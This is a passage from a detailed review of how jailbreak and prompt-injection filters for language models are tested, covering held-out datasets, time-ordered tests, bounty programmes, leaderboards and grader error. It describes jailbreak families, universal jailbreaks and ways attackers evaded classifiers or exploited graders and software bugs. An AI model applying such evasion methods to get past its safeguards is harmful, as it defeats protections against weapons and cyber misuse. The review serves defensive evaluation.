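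Six other remedies did little better. Training the classifier to hide which dataset a prompt came from added 0.4 points, but its effect on individual datasets was erratic. Giving small datasets more weight lowered the score by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing attacks against harmless prompts changed nothing. Switching off 22 shortcut features on another model, Gemma-3-27B, gave the largest gain, 0.7 points. Fomin didn't try every setting, so a better version of one of these methods might still work.

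Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a larger failure in simple filters that count words and short strings of characters. They collected 56,271 prompts from nine sources, removed exact duplicates to leave 43,523, then trained the filters on four sources and tested them on the other five. Every word-counting filter scored below 0.43 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, nearly all alarms had to be real, so the low scores mean the filters missed more than 70% of the attacks.

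The filters confidently labelled 72% of the withheld attacks harmless, which accounts for most of those misses. They did so because a word that never appeared in training has almost no weight. These confident errors undermine the common plan of sending only uncertain prompts to a stronger model. When Majhi and colleagues passed 20% of the test prompts to a neural network, F1 rose to 0.573, which still implies that about 60% of the attacks got through.

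Some of this failure may be due to a change of task. The training sources were mostly collections of jailbreaks, whereas Fomin classes at least two of the withheld sources as harmful requests. A filter trained to recognise jailbreaks won't necessarily recognise a harmful question asked without one. Exact matching is also a weak way to find copies, since it can't detect a request that appears plainly in one dataset and inside a jailbreak in another.

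### Leaving out an attack family

A new dataset may contain only old kinds of attack. To test the filter on a new kind, the tester labels every attack by family, removes one family from all sources, trains the filter on the other families and tests it on the removed one.

In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a small language model, to recognise jailbreaks, using two collections with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 harmless prompts. When they split the data at random into training and test sets, the filter missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 runs. When they instead left one family of jailbreaks out of training and tested the filter on it, the filter missed 4% of role-play prompts and 8% of appeals to ethics. It missed 0%, 0% and 4% of the other three families, which were variations on telling the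 target model that it has special powers or permissions.

These are good results, but some of the left-out families weren't very new to the filter. The three families about powers and permissions belong to one larger group, so when Hawkins and colleagues removed one, two close relatives stayed in the training data. The filter did worst on ethical appeals, which they consider the most distinct family.

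The labels are another weakness. People labelled only a small part of the data, including just ten ethical appeals, and classifiers with just over 80% accuracy labelled the rest. Any member of the held-out family with a wrong label would have stayed in the training set. Hawkins and colleagues also enlarged their data by translating prompts into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. They don't report whether all versions of a prompt stayed on the same side of a split, or how many prompts each family test contained. The 0% to 8% is best understood as an optimistic estimate for new families from familiar sources.

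Fomin also left entire categories out of the training data. For plain harmful requests, the filter missed 28.9% when one dataset was left out and 55.4% when the whole category was left out. The two datasets in that category are very similar, so the filter could still learn a lot from one when the other was left out. For jailbreaks and injections in documents, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset changed accuracy by about one point. Most of the loss in accuracy had already come from testing on a new source.

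In these experiments, a new source often reduced a filter's performance more than a new attack family did. The filters and data differ too much for a firm comparison, but a developer who withholds attack families while keeping the same sources probably leaves out much of the difficulty.

### New prompts for filters already in use

Outsiders usually can't retrain a company's filter with some of its data removed, so they have to test it on prompts that probably weren't in its training data. They then need to check whether those prompts differ from the old ones in any way besides being new.

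*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public filters on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young calls it the best at generalising.

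Those accuracies aren't miss rates, because they also depend on the share of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so the accuracy of a filter that let everything through would fall by about 31 points without the filter getting any worse at detecting attacks. These shares are approximate because Young's list of sources adds up to 100 more prompts than the stated total. Young's overall results for harmful and harmless prompts allow a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each filter flagged. The ranges below allow for any result on the ten new prompts that were harmless.

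| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, and far larger than the margin of 8.2 points that Young gives for the new prompts. LlamaGuard's reported loss of 26 points is almost entirely due to the different share of harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian flagged about half the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly handled a third of the harmless ones, so its small gap is hardly a recommendation. (It also sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would, without giving a verdict.)

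Novelty is less clearly the cause of Qwen3Guard's drop. Young wrote many of the new prompts as apparently legitimate business or research questions, so they are harder to judge as well as newer. Some of the labels are also debatable. One "attack" is a customer asking for a late refund after a death in the family, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a filter's developer might still have a different policy. One of the new prompts also uses a jailbreak persona that had been circulating for years. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the filters' training data, but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. Fomin's comparison is better on this point because it tests prompts from the same dataset with and without related prompts in the training data.

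*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a broader comparison that CeSIA, an AI safety organisation, ran in January and February 2025. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 direct prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from three families. CeSIA compared a handful of specialised filters with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which it asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The general models did better on a score that gives half its weight to avoiding false alarms and a quarter each to detecting harmful direct requests and jailbreaks.

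The specialised filter LLM Guard did well on jailbreaks rewritten by a language model but caught none of the requests in simple text encodings. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also caught none of the direct requests in some dangerous categories. If the 330 harmful direct prompts were split evenly over the 11 categories, each would have 30, and a filter that catches one in ten overall would have about a 4% chance of catching none of them. The weakness is therefore real, but the exact catch rate is uncertain. Prompt Guard is designed to detect attack techniques, not plain harmful questions.

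CeSIA concludes that specialised filters barely detect patterns they weren't trained on. This argument is circular, because often the main evidence that a pattern was new to a filter is that the filter missed it. Simple encodings were already a well-known trick, and the general models had probably been trained on text about them. The comparison between filters and general models is useful to someone choosing a filter in early 2025, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that were new to both.

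Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, looked at what happens when an owner sets a detector's threshold on one dataset and keeps it for others. Biswas took three released detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of PromptGuard 2, and set each one's threshold to block 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the Deepset collection.

| Attacks (number) | ProtectAI v2 missed | PromptGuard 2, 86M missed | PromptGuard 2, 22M missed |
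|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, Deepset (263) | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Harmful text injected in documents (60) | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions in documents that change the model's task (150) | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks (396) | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The false-positive rate also changed. The 86M version of PromptGuard 2 had a miss rate of only 1.0% on the jailbreak collection, but it also blocked 16.6% of the harmless prompts there. The 21.7% has a wide 95% interval, from 11.7% to 33.3%, because the set of harmful injections is small.

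The study's title refers to the detectors' confidence when they missed attacks. Biswas measured this as the average of $1-p$ over the misses, where $p$ is the detector's estimated probability of an attack, and it was always between 0.99 and 1.00. These high values are largely a consequence of the thresholds, which were between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than 0.972.

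The average score over all attacks is more informative. On harmful injections in documents, the larger PromptGuard 2 gave an average probability of only about 0.09, even though it caught 78% of them at its threshold of 0.004, so an owner can't treat that score as the probability of an attack. Biswas also compared scores for the same instructions alone and inside ordinary documents. For instructions with harmless wording, ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.523 alone to 0.070 inside documents, even though such a filter should find instructions hidden in documents.

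Put together, the tests of the larger PromptGuard 2 show how little one published figure says about the next collection of attacks:

| Source and attacks | Missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Biswas, jailbreaks | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Meta's private test, English jailbreaks | 2.5% | 1% |
| Fomin, jailbreaks | 51.5% | 0.4% |
| Biswas, direct injections | 53.2% | 1% |
| Biswas, task-changing instructions in documents | 69.3% | 14.5% |

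### Testing on later attacks

A time-ordered test needs the date each attack first appeared. The tester trains the filter on everything up to a cut-off date, freezes the filter and its threshold, and measures how often it misses attacks in each later period. To test a retraining schedule, the tester adds each period's data to the training set after testing on it. Malware detection researchers have already used tests of this kind.

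Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat, covering February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums, after extensive relabelling by hand. To simulate popularity, they produced the other 3,000 by drawing ten for each day from 76 jailbreaks on a website where users voted on them. Half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest trends. They attached a different harmful request to almost every jailbreak.

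Their filter was a small Llama model that they trained on the first month. Left unchanged, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They compared it with versions that they retrained every week, each time testing on the following week:

| Filter | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 13.1% | not given |
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
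| Weekly retraining, human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly retraining, the filter's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The figures for the unchanged filter have a margin of 2 points, so its rate at 1% is especially uncertain. The last row is for a filter that received no human labels after the first month. Each week it classified the new prompts, and Piet and colleagues retrained it as if its classifications were correct. Surprisingly, this worked as well as human labels. The reason is that the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new one usually resembled an older one enough for the filter to detect it, and retraining then helped the filter detect jailbreaks that were slightly more different.

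The same procedure could make the filter worse at catching an attack unlike anything in training, because the filter would label the attack harmless and then be trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose a separate monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt can get a model to answer other harmful requests. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of about 1%, but caught some machine-optimised attacks that the retrained filter had missed.

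The test is easier than nine months of entirely new attacks would be. Since 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated draws from 76 originals, the filter was often tested on a jailbreak it had already trained on, with a new request attached. This imitates users copying popular jailbreaks fairly well, but it gives much less evidence about new families than 3,900 separate attacks would. A 28-day window holds about 360 jailbreaks, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 20 prompts, and one or two popular originals could account for most of them.

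The dates also favor the filter. Piet and colleagues count each jailbreak from the website as starting on the day its vote total peaked, which leaves out its earliest use. Even if the filter is frozen in early 2023, the underlying Llama model came out in 2024, so its original training text may have included discussions of the jailbreaks that the test treats as new.

### From a new family to a fix

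Weekly retraining helps only after the owner has something to learn from. The cost of a new family depends on how many attacks it carries before a fix is in place, and a miss rate from any one test doesn't include that. Suppose new families arrive at a rate of $a$ per week and each takes $T$ weeks to fix, counting from its first use. On average, $aT$ families are then in circulation without a fix. If each carries a share $w$ of all attacks, the unfixed families together carry

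$$q = a\,T\,w .$$

With a miss rate of $m_{\text{new}}$ before the fix and $m_{\text{known}}$ for everything else, the average miss rate is

$$M = (1-q)\,m_{\text{known}} + q\,m_{\text{new}} .$$

In an invented example, a new attack family appears every four weeks, and each accounts for 4% of attacks. The filter misses 60% of attacks from a new family and 5% from known ones. The owner takes six weeks to notice each family, then waits an average of two weeks for the next retraining, which happens every four weeks. $T$ is therefore eight weeks, and $q = 0.25 \times 8 \times 0.04 = 8\%$.

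| Change | Weeks to a fix | Attacks from unfixed families | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8% | 9.4% |
| Retrain weekly | 6.5 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Notice in three weeks | 5 | 5% | 7.8% |
| Both | 3.5 | 3.5% | 6.9% |

Noticing a new attack family three weeks sooner helps more than retraining the filter four times as often, because most of the delay in fixing the filter comes before anyone notices the family. If 10,000 attacks arrive each week and 4% belong to the new family, 3,200 attacks from that family arrive during the eight weeks before a fix. The filter misses 1,920 of them (60%), compared with the 160 (5%) it would miss at its rate for known families.

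The miss rate can stay below its average for long periods and rise well above it for short ones. A family that arrives once every 40 weeks and accounts for 40% of attacks gives the same average of 9.4%, but the miss rate is 5% for 32 weeks and 27% for the other eight. An owner who measured it during a month at 5% would see no sign of the higher rate. New attacks may also spread quickly and then fade. A fix after eight weeks would then come too late for most of the traffic, and the simple formula would understate the exposure.

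A filter's owner can estimate $m_{\text{new}}$ by testing on attack families left out of training, get a rough arrival rate from a collection of attacks with dates, and get $T$ from records of past fixes. Those records include only families that somebody eventually noticed, so the average delay will look too short.

Retraining on a few examples as soon as someone reports a new family can shorten the last part of the delay. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024), and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that their work could contribute to it. How well it works depends on how much the prompts within a family vary, as Chang and colleagues found with their filter. The owner has to check the known families after each fix, because repairing MTK on some models made it miss more known attacks, which would raise $m_{\text{known}}$.

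### Recorded attacks don't respond to the filter

All three designs are static tests, including the ones that use dates. People who wrote jailbreaks in 2023 were adapting to the chatbots of that year, not to Piet and colleagues' filter, which didn't exist yet. If the filter had been in use, a jailbreak it blocked might have disappeared within days or come back in a different form, and the data for the following months would have been different. Piet and colleagues state that they assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or doesn't try to evade it. Fomin likewise warns that a small gap when datasets are left out of training is not evidence that a filter can withstand an adaptive attacker.

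Young's 145 prompts are static for the same reason. Young wrote them to be difficult, but each filter processed each prompt once, and nobody rewrote the ones a filter caught. Public collections are also biased, because they contain attacks that someone chose to share or managed to detect, and an attacker with a working method has good reason to keep it private.

A static test can still give a reasonable estimate for users who copy jailbreaks from a website, if the tester weights each jailbreak by how often people use it. When someone reads each refusal and tries again, the miss rate on recorded attacks is only the chance that their first attempt gets through.

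## Testing with people and programs that adapt to the filter

An adaptive attacker needs only one prompt that works and can use each refusal to choose what to try next. An adaptive test therefore measures how much effort it takes to find an attack that gets through. That effort can be small even when the filter misses only a tiny fraction of a fixed set of attacks.

Suppose an attacker has 100 versions of a prompt and the filter passes exactly one. A static test on all 100 gives a miss rate of 1%. If the attacker tries them in random order, they find the one that works after about 50 attempts on average, and can then reuse it with a new request each time. If they send 1,000 prompts in all, the filter misses about 95% of them. If the attacker also learns enough from each refusal to rule out half the remaining versions, the search takes about seven attempts.

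With $T$ for the number of attempts until the first success, an adaptive test estimates

$$A(B) = \Pr[T \le B],$$

the probability of at least one success within a budget of $B$ attempts. For the attacker who tries versions at random, $A(1)$ is 1% and $A(50)$ is 50%. For the one who learns from refusals, $A(7)$ is already close to 100%. The filter is the same in both cases, so $A(B)$ describes a filter and an attacker together. (The owner can also change it, for example by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.)

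*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that defeated twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported low attack success rates.

### What the testers have to work with

Skilled testers may get through every system they try, in which case the success rate can't distinguish one system from another, but the time they need still can. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reported a 100% success rate across all the systems tested, but the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

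The number of attempts matters just as much. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a public arena where more than 23,000 people have competed in jailbreak and prompt-injection contests, and it builds benchmarks from their attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. If the 15 attacks were independent, the rates for a single attack would be about 0.16% and 17%. Nemotron's rate would then be about 110 times Gemini's for one attack, compared with 41 times for 15, and the ratio would keep shrinking with more attacks because both rates approach 100%.

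A program can take the place of the human tester. Business Standard reported on a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation. This rule suits gradual attacks, but it also makes the failure rate depend on conversation length, so testers have to report that length with the result. Programs differ in skill, as people do, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found such a difference between the two they compared.

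### Anthropic's first bounty programme

One of the largest tests with human attackers was on an early version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both the prompt and the answer. They are named after a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content that a language model follows when it generates training examples. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 of 800 applicants, from experienced red-teamers to newcomers. They estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants tried to find one method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

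Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got answered. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could resubmit a report once after hearing which answers had passed. Few real attackers get that much help. But participants were paid for an answer once it had half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to improve an attack beyond that point.

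Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate the hours participants spent, rather than timing them directly. They divided the logs into fixed blocks of time, counted the blocks in which each person was active, and calibrated the totals against the hours participants reported in a survey. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is near the bottom of that interval, though the self-reports may have made the whole estimate too high. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour, which may not have attracted the most skilled attackers.

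None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant answered six by combining several reports. Sharma and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

That conclusion depends on the threshold for a successful attack. In nine reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Cunningham and colleagues later defined a serious breach as more than five of eight questions answered, which scales to seven or more of ten, so all nine would have counted. The conclusion also depends on the choice of questions, since the model answered the easiest one at half detail in over 30 reports but the hardest in only four.

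The tested version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had put robustness first, and they acknowledge that this refusal rate was impractical. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand this group of attackers for several thousand hours, but it didn't measure how well a filter with a tolerable false-positive rate would do.

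### How much the prompt classifier contributed

The bounty results don't give a miss rate for the prompt classifier, because the classifiers checked answers as well as prompts. Sharma and colleagues later separated the effects of the prompt and answer checks by replaying a random tenth of the participants' queries against different versions of the system.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
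| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
| The same model with a prompt classifier | 2% |
| The same model with prompt and answer classifiers | 0.5% |

Adding the prompt classifier cut successes from about 14% to 2%, leaving roughly one in seven of the successful attacks. The answer classifier then removed three quarters of those. The figure for the model with no safety training is surprisingly low, since such a model should answer almost anything. Sharma and colleagues think participants changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers, so many answers no longer contained what the grader was looking for.

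The replay is a static test, even though people had adapted these queries to a live system. They were trying to get past two classifiers at once. Someone facing only the prompt classifier could have focused on evading it and might have done much better than 2%.

The same caution applies to the improved version that Sharma and colleagues built next, which the bounty participants never attacked. They trained smaller classifiers on rules about chemical weapons, and these raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The held-out part of that set had 5,681 attempts built with methods absent from the training data, including some designed specifically to get past classifiers. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset within a limit on false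 alarms, which probably makes the result look better than it should.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary published with the later study, reports that a bounty programme on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues' programme had produced none, so the finding presumably comes from a separate public trial. The summary also gives the 4.4% success rate. The two results are compatible because a classifier can stop 95% of a fixed collection of attacks and still have a weakness that one person can use for nearly every question in a domain.

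### Four systems and twenty-one breaches

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar programmes on four later systems. They call a serious breach a "high-risk vulnerability", and they call an attack "universal" only if it gets answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | What the classifiers read | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
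|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | Prompt alone, answer alone | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier | Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage system | Prompt and answer together | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | Prompt and answer together, plus the model's internal activations | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

All four systems read the model's answers, so none of these rates is the miss rate of an input filter. They also aren't miss rates in the usual sense, because the denominator includes every query that testers sent while developing an attack, and most of those were experiments. Once someone has found a working attack, it may succeed almost every time until the owner fixes the weakness. A rate of 0.005 per thousand queries shows how rarely testers found such an attack, but not how much harmful use would follow.

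Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers were universal, and testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to develop them. The single classifier had one universal attack, which took 100 hours. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took an average of 33 hours to find, and none was universal. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, the longest time to a first vulnerability for any of the four systems. Someone therefore found the single classifier's other weakness in less than 30 hours, so 100 hours is not a good estimate of the typical effort needed to break that system.

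The falling rates suggest progress, but testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the last three systems. They found one in the 198,000 queries to the final system. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and even at the rate for the two separate classifiers, only 3.7.

The programmes also changed over time. For the two-stage and final systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, and shifted money toward attacks that answered more questions. They also gave testers the old questions with the grading rubrics, which improved the submissions. These changes should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the later systems may be better than their rates suggest. But testers also no longer needed credits to send queries. This encourages people to send more queries per idea, which lowers the number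 of vulnerabilities per thousand queries without making the system safer. In the final programme, testers sent about 114 queries per estimated hour. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers mattered more.

They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This is a sensible way to remove ordinary chat, but it would also remove the queries of a tester so skilled that the classifiers hardly ever stopped them.

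The choice of testers is a bigger source of uncertainty. Only experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, and Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable result from such experts for the final system. The failure to find one in the final system is therefore evidence about what people like the bounty participants can do in about 1,700 hours, and it would be risky to assume that a well-funded team would also fail.

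### FAR.AI's fixed attacks on complete systems

Anthropic's programmes cover only its own systems. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, compared several companies' systems by running the same attacks against each. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 attack building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

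They tested each combination on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. The results for the four newest models, from July 2026, were:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
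|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert didn't tailor attacks to either model and mostly used building blocks that tend to work. Random and expert-guided attacks succeeded in much the same areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and area. Random search was therefore a good guide to where these two models were weak, but it greatly underestimated how often a knowledgeable attacker would succeed.

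The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), they measure how hard an attack is to find and aren't market prices. For the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, the cost is a statistical lower limit that depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised this limit, even if the models were unchanged.

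Timm and colleagues tested complete systems through the companies' APIs. A refusal could come from a filter on the prompt or the answer, a monitor on the model's reasoning, or the model's own training, so the results don't give a miss rate for any input filter.

The attacks also did not adapt to the target. Some included follow-up messages, but these were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly query a system and adjust the attack, because running them for so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive. They note that such methods are especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

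For these reasons the results give only a lower bound on the risk. Grok 4.5 is at least as vulnerable as the 385 universal jailbreaks show, since anyone could combine the same public techniques. Bounty participants found serious weaknesses in all four of the Anthropic systems described above, so it would be unwise to conclude that a later Claude model has none just because 1,500 fixed attacks failed.

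FAR.AI uses the comparison to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it by using reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of these public techniques reliably gets harmful help. Timm and colleagues argue that failing is informative because other companies already have working defences against the same attacks, but they don't treat passing as proof of security. This is a fair use of a static test, and it lets buyers rule out weak systems without waiting for an expensive bounty programme.

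A newer model may improve in some areas but not others. Using the expert's attacks, Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found a similar number or more on Grok 4.5. Neither an overall count nor a test of biological requests alone would show this difference.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

Every count so far depends on a grader, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer was harmful enough. Timm and colleagues automatically scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. To check the result, members of their team labelled 600 answers by hand. The automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

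Errors of that size can have a large effect when a study uses a cut-off. If an attack really works on a share $p$ of requests, the grader will on average record a success rate of

$$0.764\,p + 0.023\,(1-p).$$

For this to reach 75%, $p$ has to be about 98%. An attack that actually works on 85% of requests would score around 65%, so Timm and colleagues wouldn't count it as universal. The cut-off is also stricter in some areas than in others, because the grader's miss rate varies. The grader missed 11.4% of successes in cyberattacks, so a true success rate of about 84% would be enough there. In biology it missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67%.

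This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for the strongest attacks. The grader recognised ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3, which would be unlikely if it missed a third of their successes. Timm and colleagues also balanced most of their labelled sample between answers the grader had accepted and answers it had rejected, so the share of missed successes in that sample can be quite different from the share for an attack that nearly always works. Still, the grader's errors clearly make the published counts of universal jailbreaks too low.

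In Anthropic's first programme, by contrast, participants made the filter appear to miss more than it did. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got answers so long that they covered many items in the rubric. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's. They think participants targeted the grader because attackers go for the weakest part of a system.

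Business Standard reported that Anthropic, in its November 2026 paper, warned that language models used as graders may favour longer responses, overlook harmful information, and prefer models from the same company. That last preference is a problem for any company that uses its own model to grade attacks on its own products.

The grader must also decide what counts as part of the system. One report in the first programme seemed to answer all ten questions, but it had benefited from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the answer classifier had flagged the text. Sharma and colleagues excluded the report because the classifier had worked correctly. That is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but the report should count if an owner wants to know how often harmful answers reach users, since an attacker can exploit weaknesses in the surrounding software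 as well as in the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also encountered infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole deployment.

When people outside a company find a jailbreak, the company usually decides how serious it is. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to play down such findings, and that they dispute severity even with established testing organisations. Gleave has an interest too, as the leader of FAR.AI, but the developers' conflict of interest is clear without Gleave's account. A public record of accepted jailbreaks will tend to undercount the real ones if the companies that decide what to accept also benefit from a low count.

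### Attacks that get through but spoil the answer

Some methods of getting a prompt past the classifiers make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but its score fell to 32.3% with one attack and 49% with another. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

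An input filter that passes either prompt has missed an attack, and the miss rate should include it. The attacker may still gain nothing, because a non-expert may not notice serious mistakes in the instructions and may fail as a result. Grading against an unprotected model's answer captures some of this loss of quality, since a confused answer will usually cover fewer of the expected points. But a rubric mainly checks whether certain details are present. The people who labelled answers for FAR.AI weren't specialists in weapons or biology. They judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct.

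The loss of quality can add up when a task has many steps. In an illustrative model from Sharma and colleagues, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The model's weakest assumption is that the steps are independent, since an attacker with a universal jailbreak may get good answers at every step. This is the main reason Anthropic and FAR.AI count universal jailbreaks separately from single successes.

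Future attacks may also do less damage to the model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks whose damage differed by 17 percentage points, and took the gap as a sign that attackers could probably develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

### A common scale for severity

These differences in grading make it hard to compare results from different companies. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and publish false-positive rates with their results. Publishing those rates would at least have made it clear that Anthropic's first bounty programme tested a system that refused 44% of traffic.

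In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a draft method for rating individual jailbreaks. It covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards, as Business Standard's *Explained* describes. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*, a rater gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

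| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what a model without safeguards could do |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works in at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
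| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the other two measure likelihood. The rater combines them into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits how far the other scores can move that rating. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

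The scale would distinguish between findings that are equal in a simple count. A jailbreak assembled from public techniques for a few dollars would score high on ease of discovery, and one that took a paid specialist 100 hours would score lower. The similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 also gives less weight to attacks that make the model's answers worse. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain in that draft if only some of its outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

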